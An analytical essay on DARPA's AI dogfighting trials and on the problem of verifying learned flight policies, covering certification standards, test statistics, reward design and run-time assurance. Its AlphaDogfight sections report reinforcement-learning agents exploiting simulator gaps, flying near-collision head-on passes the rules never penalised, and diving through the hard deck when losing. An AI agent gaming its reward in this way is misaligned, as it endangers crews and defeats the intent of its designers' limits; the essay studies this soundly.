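# What AI air combat trials show about verifying learned flight policies

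## The trials and the verification problem

Since 2019 the United States military has run trials in which trained computer programs fly fighter aircraft on their own in mock combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense, started the trials under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The early trials took place in simulators. From December 2022 the programs also flew a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses to test experimental flight controls. A safety pilot sat on board, ready to take over.

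The mock combat was dogfighting, which means fighting at such close range that the pilots can see each other's aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, quotes Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, as saying that seeing the programme as only a dogfighting jet "misses the point". Dogfighting was the problem to solve so that people could start testing autonomous systems in the air.

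The main dates are these:

- 2019: DARPA began ACE, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).
- August 2020: the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament between programs flying simulated F-16s, ended with the winner defeating an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.
- December 2022: programs from four teams controlled the X-62A in flight, the first time that ACE had put them in a full-size fighter.
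- September 2023: the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, by the dating of the trade publication The Air Current, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) made the fights public the following April.
- July 2026: DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16, one of a group converted under a programme called VENOM, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take control back at the flip of a switch.
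- August 2026: Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reported that the X-62A had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a T-38, a jet trainer.

Until these flights, machine learning had been banned from flight controls. Kohler attributes the ban to high risk and a lack of independent control. Engineers have an established way of showing that a hand-written flight program is fit to fly, but it does not work for learned programs. This problem lay behind the ban, and the trials did not solve it.

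### Policies, rewards and limits

The trials test a policy, which is a function that takes in what the aircraft senses (its own speed, height and attitude, and the opponent's position) and returns control commands. This is written a = π(o), where o is the observation, a the action and π the policy. The policy here is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An agent is the policy together with the software that feeds it data and passes its commands to the aircraft.

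Reinforcement learning sets the network's weights by trial and error. At each time step of a simulated flight, the network receives an observation and issues a command. The simulator returns the next observation and a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to make commands that led to more reward more likely. Training takes thousands to millions of these interactions, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a safety analysis of a planned flight test.

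Penalizing a violation during training does not guarantee that a policy will avoid it. Suppose a policy has to stay above 5,000 feet, and its designers give it 100 points for a winning shot and subtract 10 for each dip below that altitude. A dip then raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance of the shot by more than ten percentage points. If such dips exist, the policy will learn to make them, and this is not a malfunction, because they increase the reward it was trained on. Raising the penalty may produce a policy that stays too high to be useful. Hobbs and colleagues therefore planned to use "soft" constraints in training, meaning ones that were desirable but not required, and to have a separate system handle collisions and airspace boundaries.

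Dogfighting makes verification harder because it pushes an aircraft towards its limits. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. Load factor is lift divided by weight, and the pilot feels it as "g". In a level turn it equals one over the cosine of the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank means 2 g and an 80-degree bank nearly 6 g. The limits also depend on one another. Stall speed grows with the square root of the load factor, so at 4 g it is twice as high as in straight and level flight. A hard pull that is harmless at one speed can therefore stall the aircraft at another, so a list of forbidden commands can't capture the limits.

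### How flight software gets approved

The foundational standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C. It grades software from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, and requires more evidence at higher levels. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the standard's objectives one by one to find out which a neural network could meet. Two ideas matter most, traceability and coverage, and the 5,000-foot rule illustrates both.

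In a conventional autopilot, the rule would start as a high-level requirement that the system shall not command flight below 5,000 feet. An engineer would turn it into something a programmer can implement, such as "if the altitude predicted three seconds ahead is under 5,000 feet, level the wings and pull up". The programmer would write this as an if-statement, and testers would write one case in which the condition holds and one in which it doesn't. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow the rule to the code and tests that implement and check it, and can follow any line of code back to the rule that justifies it.

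Testers then measure coverage by running every test that the requirements call for and identifying any code that never ran. Such code means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the program contains behaviour nobody asked for. At the most demanding level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Unlike the autopilot, a trained network has no single parameter that sets the 5,000-foot limit. Even a small network, with 20 inputs, two inner layers of 64 units and four outputs, has 5,764 parameters. Any tendency to stay high is spread over all of them, and the same parameters also govern how the network turns, accelerates and aims. A reviewer who starts from the rule therefore can't trace it to a specific parameter and check it there.

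Coverage fails as a test because it becomes trivially easy to achieve. A network's code is a loop of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, so a single random input can execute all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that a perfect score is then meaningless, because the behaviour depends on the data rather than the code. They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows for, but the standard would then require checking all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. That is practical for a short table of settings, but they judged it impossible for a large network.

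The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, traces the difficulty of assuring learned systems to design in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Ordinarily a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain why it follows. With a learned system "those links are broken", because the lowest-level requirement is the trained network. Randomness has little to do with this difficulty, although Kohler's article calls the X-62A's software "non-deterministic". A network whose weights stay fixed after training can give the same output every time for the same input. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and is even harder to assure.

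Less critical software can avoid this problem because level D, the lowest level with any objectives, does not require traceable low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network could meet all of that level's objectives. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that others have since reached level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. The usual methods are not enough above level C. A policy with full control of a crewed fighter belongs at the highest level, because its failure can destroy the aircraft and kill its crew.

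A new standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, has been in development for years. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the plan for the standard, which is to keep as much of DO-178C as possible and add a second cycle of design and checking for the trained model. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming.

The X-62A did not have to meet DO-178C before flying, because that standard governs civil products and the Air Force approves its own test flights. The FAA's roadmap also recommends gaining experience in experimental aircraft first, without the assurance that passenger service would require. But the engineers at Edwards still had to persuade the Air Force that a jet with two people aboard would return safely.

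### How much flying would be enough

If nobody can inspect the policy, the natural alternative is to fly it a great deal and count the failures. Hobbs and colleagues dismissed this approach, claiming that traditional verification of an autonomous control system "may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing", but the claim in the source they cite is different.

It is a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and it is about cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles self-driving vehicles would have to cover to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Their simplest case assumes a perfect record. If the chance of a failure in any one mile is p, the chance of n clean miles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, the tester needs enough miles to push that number down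 to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using that rate for p gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes about 11 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". So the phrase "hundreds of billions" does come from their report, but they were counting miles. At their 25 miles an hour, 215 billion miles is about 8.6 billion hours. Hobbs and colleagues most likely miswrote miles as hours when they cited the report, and in any case nothing in it concerns aircraft.

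The argument still holds after the correction because the formula works for hours as well as miles, and for dips below 5,000 feet as well as deaths. Thirty flight hours without a dip show, at 95% confidence, only that the policy breaks the floor no more than about once in ten hours. Civil regulators commonly want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that would take three billion hours without one (three divided by one billionth). Even a modest target for a military test aircraft, say one loss in 100,000 hours, would take 300,000 hours without a loss, or a thousand years for a single jet flying 300 hours a year.

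This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND conclusion only for someone who knows nothing about the vehicle except how far it has gone without an accident. The second is that the system and its use stay the same throughout, so strictly, each change that affects behaviour restarts the count. The X-62A trials were nowhere near meeting this second assumption, as Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

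### Four claims about one altitude limit

The first assumption is the one engineers can do something about, by bringing in other kinds of evidence. Four words for such evidence recur in writing about these trials, and people often use them interchangeably. But the words stand for quite different claims about the policy that has to stay above 5,000 feet.

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification. The specification here requires altitude h(t) to be at least 5,000 feet at every moment t. To make it exact, an engineer must also define the starting conditions X and the disturbances W that it covers, such as gusts and the opponent's manoeuvres. Verifying the policy then means showing that the aircraft it flies keeps h(t) ≥ 5,000 for every start in X and every disturbance in W. Only a proof or an exhaustive check can establish this for every case, and a proof applies to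 a mathematical model of the aircraft, which may not match the real one.

Such proofs exist for neural networks, but they are narrow. Christensen and colleagues review the work on collision-avoidance networks, including the use of a tool called Reluplex to prove ten safety properties of early versions. The computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. A method called Safety Nets, introduced earlier by other researchers, goes further for a special case. The designers of collision-avoidance networks already have a large table with the right advice for each combination of positions and headings on a grid, so they can compare the network with every entry and store a correction wherever it errs. Christensen and colleagues compared many designs of this kind. In the best of them, the network matched at least 97% of the entries, and the stored corrections covered the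 rest. Nobody has such a table for a dogfight, and anyone who did would have little reason to train a policy except to save memory.

*Validation* means showing that the specification is the right one. A policy could pass verification and still hit a hill. Edwards lies roughly 2,300 feet above sea level, so a limit of 5,000 feet above sea level leaves about 2,700 feet of air over the runway and less over high ground. Validation has to establish whether that is enough to recover from a spin, whether the limit should be measured from the ground instead, and whether it still makes sense when the opponent is at 5,200 feet and diving. These questions call for pilots, terrain maps and accident records, because mathematical analysis of the policy can't answer them.

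*Testing* means running the system and watching what it does. It directly supports only claims about the flights made, such as that the aircraft stayed above 5,000 feet in N flights with those starts and those gusts. Going beyond those flights takes statistics of the kind that Kalra and Paddock used, or an argument that the chosen cases were the worst ones. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that testing can never demonstrate the absence of bad behaviour. Testing is good at finding bad behaviour, though, and it uses the real aircraft rather than a model. It can also expose a bad specification, as when a pilot dislikes a manoeuvre that the specification allows. DO-178C counts tests as "verification", which causes confusion because a program that has "passed verification" may have passed only tests.

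In *run-time assurance*, a second, simpler system monitors the aircraft's state during flight and overrides the policy before the aircraft breaks the limit. Engineers then don't have to show that the policy is right. They have to show that the whole system keeps h(t) ≥ 5,000 for every start in X, every disturbance in W and *every policy*. This looks like a stronger claim, but it is often far easier to prove because it doesn't depend on how the network behaves. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the recovery manoeuvre and the sensors that both depend on.

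The override has to begin above 5,000 feet. Suppose the jet is descending at 400 feet per second and the recovery can slow the descent by 3 g, about 97 feet per second every second. Stopping the descent takes 400² / (2 × 97), or roughly 830 feet. If the monitor reacts half a second late, the jet loses another 200 feet. At 5,600 feet in that dive, the aircraft still obeys the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, so it will sometimes interrupt a policy that was about to pull up anyway. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly asked designers to set acceptable rates for both missed dangers and needless interventions.

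The X-62A trials relied on this last kind of claim. The aircraft's safety system, which predates the AI by more than two decades, monitors over 200 limits and hands control to the safety pilot when the aircraft approaches one. Gray could therefore call the agents "completely unproven robots" in an interview with The Air Current and also rate every test flight as low risk, because the rating applied to the aircraft with all its protections and not to the policy alone. Such a rating covers only the dangers that somebody thought to monitor. A system that enforces a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, for example, does not prevent two jets from colliding at 10,000.

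## What the AlphaDogfight agents were rewarded for

The AlphaDogfight Trials also had nothing to stop two jets from colliding, but the jets were simulated. DARPA ran the trials from September 2019 to August 2020 as a preliminary to ACE. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and staged the events. Eight teams entered agents, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The scoring rules and the second-placed agent's reward function are public, so readers can compare what that team rewarded with what its policy did.

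### The rules of the fight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), written by Lockheed Martin's team, gives the fullest account of the rules. Each fight set one simulated F-16 against another. JSBSim, an open-source program, calculated how each aircraft moved and rotated in response to its controls. An agent could set its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It received its own position, speed, attitude and fuel, along with its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. The simulator added no sensor noise, so each agent always received its opponent's exact position.

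An aircraft lost when its health reached zero. Gunfire reduced health gradually, but an aircraft that descended below the hard deck, at 1,000 feet, lost immediately. The simulator did not prevent aircraft from descending below it. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The gun had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone extending from its nose. The cone was 2 degrees wide, so the nose had to point within 1 degree of the target. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

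(3000 − d) / 2500,

which rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Closer than 500 feet, the gun did nothing.

### Objectives, penalties and constraints

An *objective* is the quantity that training is meant to maximize. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the expected total reward, E[Σ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at time step t. Aurora Flight Sciences, one of the four finalists, stated its objective in the trials as "Enemy Health = 0" in workshop slides by Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*.

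A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward in the objective, like the 10 points subtracted for each dip below 5,000 feet in the earlier example. If cₜ is 1 when the aircraft is too low and 0 otherwise, the designers train the policy to maximise E[Σ (rₜ − λcₜ)], where λ is the amount subtracted for each time step spent too low. The "soft" constraints that Hobbs and colleagues planned to use in training are penalties in this sense.

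A *constraint* rules out some behaviour no matter how much reward it earns. The designers now want the policy with the largest E[Σ rₜ] among those that keep h(t) ≥ 1,000 at every moment. Enforcing the constraint, rather than just stating it, takes a proof about the policy or run-time assurance.

The 300-second time limit was a constraint on the agents, because no command could make a fight last longer. The hard deck was enforced by a penalty, since an agent could fly through it but would then lose the fight. That penalty matters to an agent that is winning, but an agent about to be shot down has almost nothing to lose by diving through the deck. This may partly explain an early problem at Heron Systems, the company that eventually won. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, quotes Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, as saying that in earlier trials its agents hit the deck almost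 half the time when they were on the defensive. Low-altitude defence is also hard to fly, so the incentive may not be the whole explanation.

### Why head-on attacks paid

Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, closing at v feet per second, and one of them keeps its nose exactly on the other. It spends 1/v seconds on each foot of the approach. Adding up the damage from 3,000 feet down to 500 gives

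∫ (3000 − d)/2500 · (1/v) dd = 1250 / v.

If both jets fly at about 560 miles an hour, their closing speed v is 1,640 feet per second and the damage is about 0.76. If full health is 1, one pass removes about three-quarters of it in a second and a half, and a second pass removes the rest.

The traditional alternative to a head-on shot is to get behind the opponent and stay there. From 1,500 feet behind, the simulated gun does 0.6 damage per second, which kills in less than two seconds. But a good opponent can keep turning to prevent this. When a fight starts on equal terms, a head-on shot is available almost immediately. It exposes both aircraft to fire, so it favours whichever agent aims better.

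The shot is much less attractive with a real gun. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander called it a low-probability shot in which the pilot has about three seconds to judge range, the plane of the opponent's motion and how far ahead to aim, while also avoiding a collision. The simulated gun hit instantly, so the agents did not need to aim ahead. The simulation also had no debris after a close kill. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* gives the danger of flying through debris as a practical reason for keeping a distance.

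The simulator apparently did not penalise collisions either. Pope and colleagues do not include collisions in their list of ways a fight could end. Aviation Week reports that the simulation left out the protective "bubble" that training rules place around each aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, describes software that managed separate instances of the JSBSim flight model. A flight model of one aircraft does not detect contact with another unless somebody adds a check. None of these accounts explicitly states that two jets could pass through each other unharmed, but that is the most likely reading.

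This omission matters because an agent can earn the full 0.76 only by flying very close to a collision course. At a closing speed of 1,640 feet per second, a jet that fires until the range is 500 feet has 0.3 seconds left before the two aircraft meet. A 9 g turn moves it only about 13 feet sideways in that time.

Training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart. Two jets on a collision course would both have to break away in opposite directions at 9 g, starting about 2,150 feet apart, to keep that distance. The pass would then do about 0.09 damage instead of 0.76. If only one jet turned, it would have to start before coming within gun range. A 500-foot separation constraint would therefore have removed nearly all the tactic's value, and a policy trained under it would probably have learned to fight quite differently.

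As this arithmetic suggests it would, the winning agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Training had made the policy good at a game that awarded points for near-collisions and, as far as anyone has reported, did not deduct any for collisions.

Other dogfighting agents handle collisions differently. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) withholds the reward for victory if the agent destroys its opponent by ramming. That removes the incentive to ram, but an accidental collision still has no penalty of its own. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), the learned policy replaces only the part of a fighter's decision logic that handles the engagement, and separate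 hand-written rules for avoiding collisions keep running unchanged. Those rules could still be wrong, but training the policy can't weaken them to get a better shot.

### Lockheed's agent

It is hard to train a policy on the damage score alone, because a policy that has only begun to learn will almost never point the aircraft's nose within 1 degree of the opponent. It therefore gets no reward and no indication of which commands were better. Engineers call such a reward sparse. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards for behaviour that ought to lead to success, such as pointing roughly towards the opponent.

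DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and that it fixes part of the solution in advance. Their own agents instead learned through a curriculum, in which the policy starts with an easy version of the task and moves to a harder one when it wins often enough. Aurora's curriculum, for example, began with the agent directly behind its opponent.

Lockheed used both methods. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, had three policies that could each fly the whole fight and a fourth, the selector, that chose among them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues trained the three first, for up to a month each, then froze their weights and trained the selector for up to a week. The agent trained at first against simple scripted aircraft, and later also against earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival teams' agents.

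The three policies differed mainly in their rewards. The "control zone" policy earned up to +1 per step for sitting behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 for being in front of the opponent's nose, so head-on was about the worst position it could be in. The two "shooter" policies had no such term. They earned the same reward for aiming whichever way the opponent faced, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. One shooter earned more for close shots than for distant ones, while the other earned the same reward over most of the gun's range.

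All four policies learned by *soft actor-critic*, a method that trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given command in a given situation. The actor, which is the policy itself, shifts towards commands with higher estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for variety, which changes the objective to

E[Σ (rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))],

where sₜ is the situation at step t, H measures how widely the policy spreads its choices and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the policy from settling too early on the first thing that works.

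The selector's reward had four parts:

| Part of the reward | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Aim | From 0 with the nose on the opponent to −1 with the nose pointing directly away |
| Own gun | Up to +5 for pointing within 1 degree of the opponent, mostly between 1,000 and 2,900 feet |
| Opponent's gun | Up to −5 when the opponent's nose points at the agent, mostly between 400 and 4,100 feet |
| Low altitude | Almost 0 above 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 below 1,200 feet |

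The last row shows that the reward for a good shot can outweigh the altitude penalty. At 1,100 feet, the selector loses 4 points a step for altitude. If it also has a good shot, it gains 5, for a net gain of 1. Without a shot, the most it can score anywhere is zero. The reward therefore favours taking the low shot, even though the aircraft is only 100 feet above the deck and going through it would end the fight and all further reward.

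Pope and colleagues gave the selector an altitude penalty even though each of the three policies had already trained with one. They wanted to keep it from learning "risky switching combinations" that would bring the aircraft too low. Each policy might stay high enough when flying alone, but one could start a dive and hand over to another too late to recover. Evidence that each policy behaves well alone therefore does not show that the combined system will.

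The penalties worked fairly well but not perfectly. Pope and colleagues tested thirteen versions of the agent in 300 fights each. Twelve had selectors trained with the altitude penalty, and together they lost 27 of their 3,600 fights by going through the deck. The other version's selector trained without that penalty, and it lost 3 of its 300 fights this way. The rates are similar, probably because the underlying policies had already learned to stay high. The version that Lockheed entered in the final event had no deck losses in its 300 test fights. By the formula for a clean record, this shows with 95% confidence only that it would break the deck in fewer than about 1% of fights against those three opponents.

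Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by around 0.000001 on different types of graphics processor. At 50 commands a second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places of the inputs and outputs. A policy's test results may therefore hold only for the hardware used in the test.

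### Heron's agent

Most public information about Heron's winning agent, Falco, comes from interviews. Brett Darcey, a vice president of Heron, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company started with soft actor-critic but stopped making progress. In early 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Darcey described the reward as very simple, based on the angle to the target, the distance to it and "some other things built off of that". Heron used learning for everything from handling the aircraft to tactics, and Darcey credited the win to this in Host's *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. Some rivals relied on hand-written expert rules or combined them with learning.

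Falco trained by a form of *self-play*, in which a policy learns by fighting other learned policies. In APL's version for its own agents, a new agent fights a pool of frozen copies of its predecessors. Once it wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the pool and training continues. The software selects stronger opponents more often, so the fights stay difficult as the agent improves.

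Heron ran a league like the one DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. The league held 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. This variety makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one opponent's habits. The approach is still in use. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) combined a league with a curriculum and a hierarchy of policies for fights in which the agents have imperfect information.

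Darcey said Falco had 31 years of simulated flight experience. That is less than a billion seconds, so Aviation Week's statement that Falco trained through "billions of dogfights" can't be right. The billions most likely refer to time steps.

Heron's agent learned to shoot head-on without anyone at Heron telling it to. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at ordinary manoeuvres that many of their fights ended in draws. The agents that found the head-on shot began to win, and Heron entered one of them in the competition. Self-play is very good at finding tactics that the rules don't forbid, but it can't teach a policy to avoid a harm that the simulator leaves out, because no opponent in the league can inflict it.

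Bell gave Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* a more precise idea of Falco's attitude to risk. The agent put equal weight on damaging the opponent and on protecting itself, and it would take a 51% chance of a kill. Suppose a pass ends either in a kill, with probability p, or in the loss of the agent's own aircraft, and that a loss counts k times as much as a kill. If declining the pass is worth nothing, then attacking is worthwhile when

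p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, which fits Bell's remark. To make the agent wait for a 95% chance, the designers would have to set k at 19. Bell said that Heron could make the agent value its own safety more highly. That would raise the penalty for losing an aircraft, but the agent would still risk the loss when the odds were good enough.

### The scores

The finals took place over three days in August 2020. On the last day, the top four teams met in a knockout of 20 fights per match. Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2, and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final.

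Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots in the final than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it appeared to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. They suspect this was a side effect of training, in which they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting. That made a single pass less decisive than it was in the tournament. They also hadn't included the opponent's remaining health in the agent's inputs, so it lost fights that it had nearly won.

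The published reward formulas for Lockheed's agent suggest a more direct cause. The reward for its own gun falls to half at 1,000 feet and to about 2% at 800 feet, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights stays close to full strength down to about 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, the agent could lose a lot of reward and gain almost none, so its best response was to move away. The tournament's scoring favored staying close, because the gun did the most damage at 500 feet. About 23% of the damage available in a head-on pass comes between 800 and 500 feet. The agent seems to have followed its reward and lost partly because that reward differed from the tournament's scoring.

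According to Bell in Aviation Week, the nose of Lockheed's aircraft kept drifting outside the 1-degree limit, while Heron's held steady. Heron's agent sent commands about 10 times a second instead of 50 and had trained for smooth control. Steadier aim may have helped Heron, but Lockheed's higher shot count makes it unlikely that aim decided the match.

Later that day, Falco fought an F-16 pilot known by the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won 5 to 0. The Navy commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down towards the hard deck, where Heron's earlier agents had often failed, but Falco stayed above it and won. Lockheed's agent also beat an instructor-course graduate 5 to 0.

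### Did the win show readiness for flight?

In a speech opening the AlphaDogfight competition, David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said that the tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers", according to the Center for Public Integrity. He spoke before the victory over Banger, so he can't have based the claim on it. Seven months later, Colonel Dan Javorsek, the manager of the ACE programme, told a defence conference that the competition "proves" that AI outperforms humans in aspects of air combat. The slides for the talk, Javorsek (2021), *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, also call it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it.

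There is a reasonable argument for this view. The agents worked the controls of a detailed F-16 model directly, whereas many earlier systems had only picked manoeuvres from a menu or flown much cruder models. At the first trial in November 2019 they struggled to fly at all, but nine months later the best of them were beating an expert. They also beat opponents they had never trained against. If a policy can handle a realistic model at the edge of its performance against an opponent trying to defeat it, much of that skill ought to carry over to a real aircraft. Bell added that trust comes from seeing a system succeed again and again in every test people can devise.

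Critics replied that the contest favoured the machine. Falco had exact data on Banger's position at every moment, which no radar or human eye provides. Darcey agreed that the agent had a great advantage but said that overcoming it had never been the point. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, wasn't surprised by the result. She thought humans had no chance because dogfighting is extremely rule-based and is won by whoever can fly longest at the edge of the aircraft's limits.

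The virtual-reality headset is a weaker objection because flying in a simulator both hurt and helped Banger. Banger lacked the physical sensations that help a pilot judge what an aircraft is doing, but could also pull 9 g without the severe physical strain of doing so in a real jet.

Falco won all five fights against Banger, but five is a small sample. If the fights were independent and Falco had the same chance of winning each one, this result shows at 95% confidence only that the chance was above 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Lockheed's matching result makes luck a much less likely explanation. Heron also had a much longer record against other agents, with 213 kills and 16 deaths by the Center for Public Integrity's count. The scores therefore establish that learned policies could beat very good pilots in this simulator.

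The most serious objection is that the tactics broke training rules, which forbid passing within 500 feet and taking shots from nearly head-on. Javorsek said that both aircraft broke these limits routinely. Banger told Aviation Week that such rules build habits, that a pilot may be uncomfortable steering into a possible collision, and that "the AI would exploit that". The human pilot had spent years learning to respect a constraint that the policy had never been trained under. Several pilots pointed out that real combat has no such rules, and Banger would have liked an autonomous aircraft that could take those shots at an enemy. But the rules do apply to test flights with people on board. A policy whose best tactic breaks the separation rule would have to be retrained or restricted before such a flight, and its 5 to 0 record is weak evidence of how well it would fight afterwards.

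Javorsek also suggested on the day that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulator. The missing collisions, which had been plainly visible, are arguably such an artifact.

The organisers responded that they had never set out to show that the agents were ready to fly. DeMay and colleagues describe the trials as a "risk-reduction effort", meaning a cheap way to find out whether the larger programme was worth attempting. The trials were meant to establish whether an AI could learn close-range air combat at all, whether companies other than the usual defence contractors could contribute, and whether a competition would speed up the work. DeMay and colleagues answer yes to each, but note that the agents benefited from unrealistic features such as perfect information. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the final, said in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top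 F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) that the trials weren't "definitive" but had produced AI that worked "in this specific scenario". Javorsek told Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, that pilots never trust simulation alone.

The reply is a good one given the trials' purpose, and it weakens Honey and Javorsek's stronger claims. None of the three questions was about whether an agent would stay within limits that its reward left out. Heron's next step was suitably modest. Darcey said the company would put its software on drones with a wingspan of two or three feet, and had chosen cheap ones "because we are going to crash them".

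## Deciding what counts as unsafe

The rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials set no minimum distance between aircraft, and the winning agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Before a learned policy flies near a crewed jet, engineers need a list of what it must not do, in a form a computer can check. They can work backwards from the accidents they want to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues, a team led from the Air Force Research Laboratory, did this for a planned flight test called "Have Leash". Engineers can also draw on the Air Force's practice combat rules for human pilots.

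### How the analysis works

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many older methods look for parts that could fail. It therefore also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, two jets with working engines, sensors and computers can still collide if the software commands the wrong turn.

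The first step is to list the losses that the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Designers can control whether the aircraft leaves its test area, but not whether there is a town below it. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, so "aircraft leaves the test area" becomes "aircraft must stay in the test area". Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards is supposed to define that word. An engineer couldn't tell what to measure from a hazard like "aircraft enters an unsafe state".

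In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram showing each controller, human or machine, along with what it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. Every controller acts on a model of what it controls, and that model may be wrong. If an autopilot's model shows the aircraft climbing when it is descending, the autopilot can send a disastrous command even if its program has no faults.

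The third step takes each command in the diagram and asks when it would create a hazard. There are four ways this can happen, which the handbook illustrates with an airliner's automatic brakes:

- *Not given:* the system does not brake after landing.
- *Given:* the system brakes during a normal takeoff.
- *Mistimed:* the system starts braking too long after touchdown.
- *Wrong duration:* the system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

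Each of these is an unsafe control action. A complete entry includes the controller, the command, the type of error, the hazard and the context. The context is essential because braking, for example, is dangerous during takeoff but necessary after landing. An entry stays on the list even if there is a backup system, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the backup may fail too.

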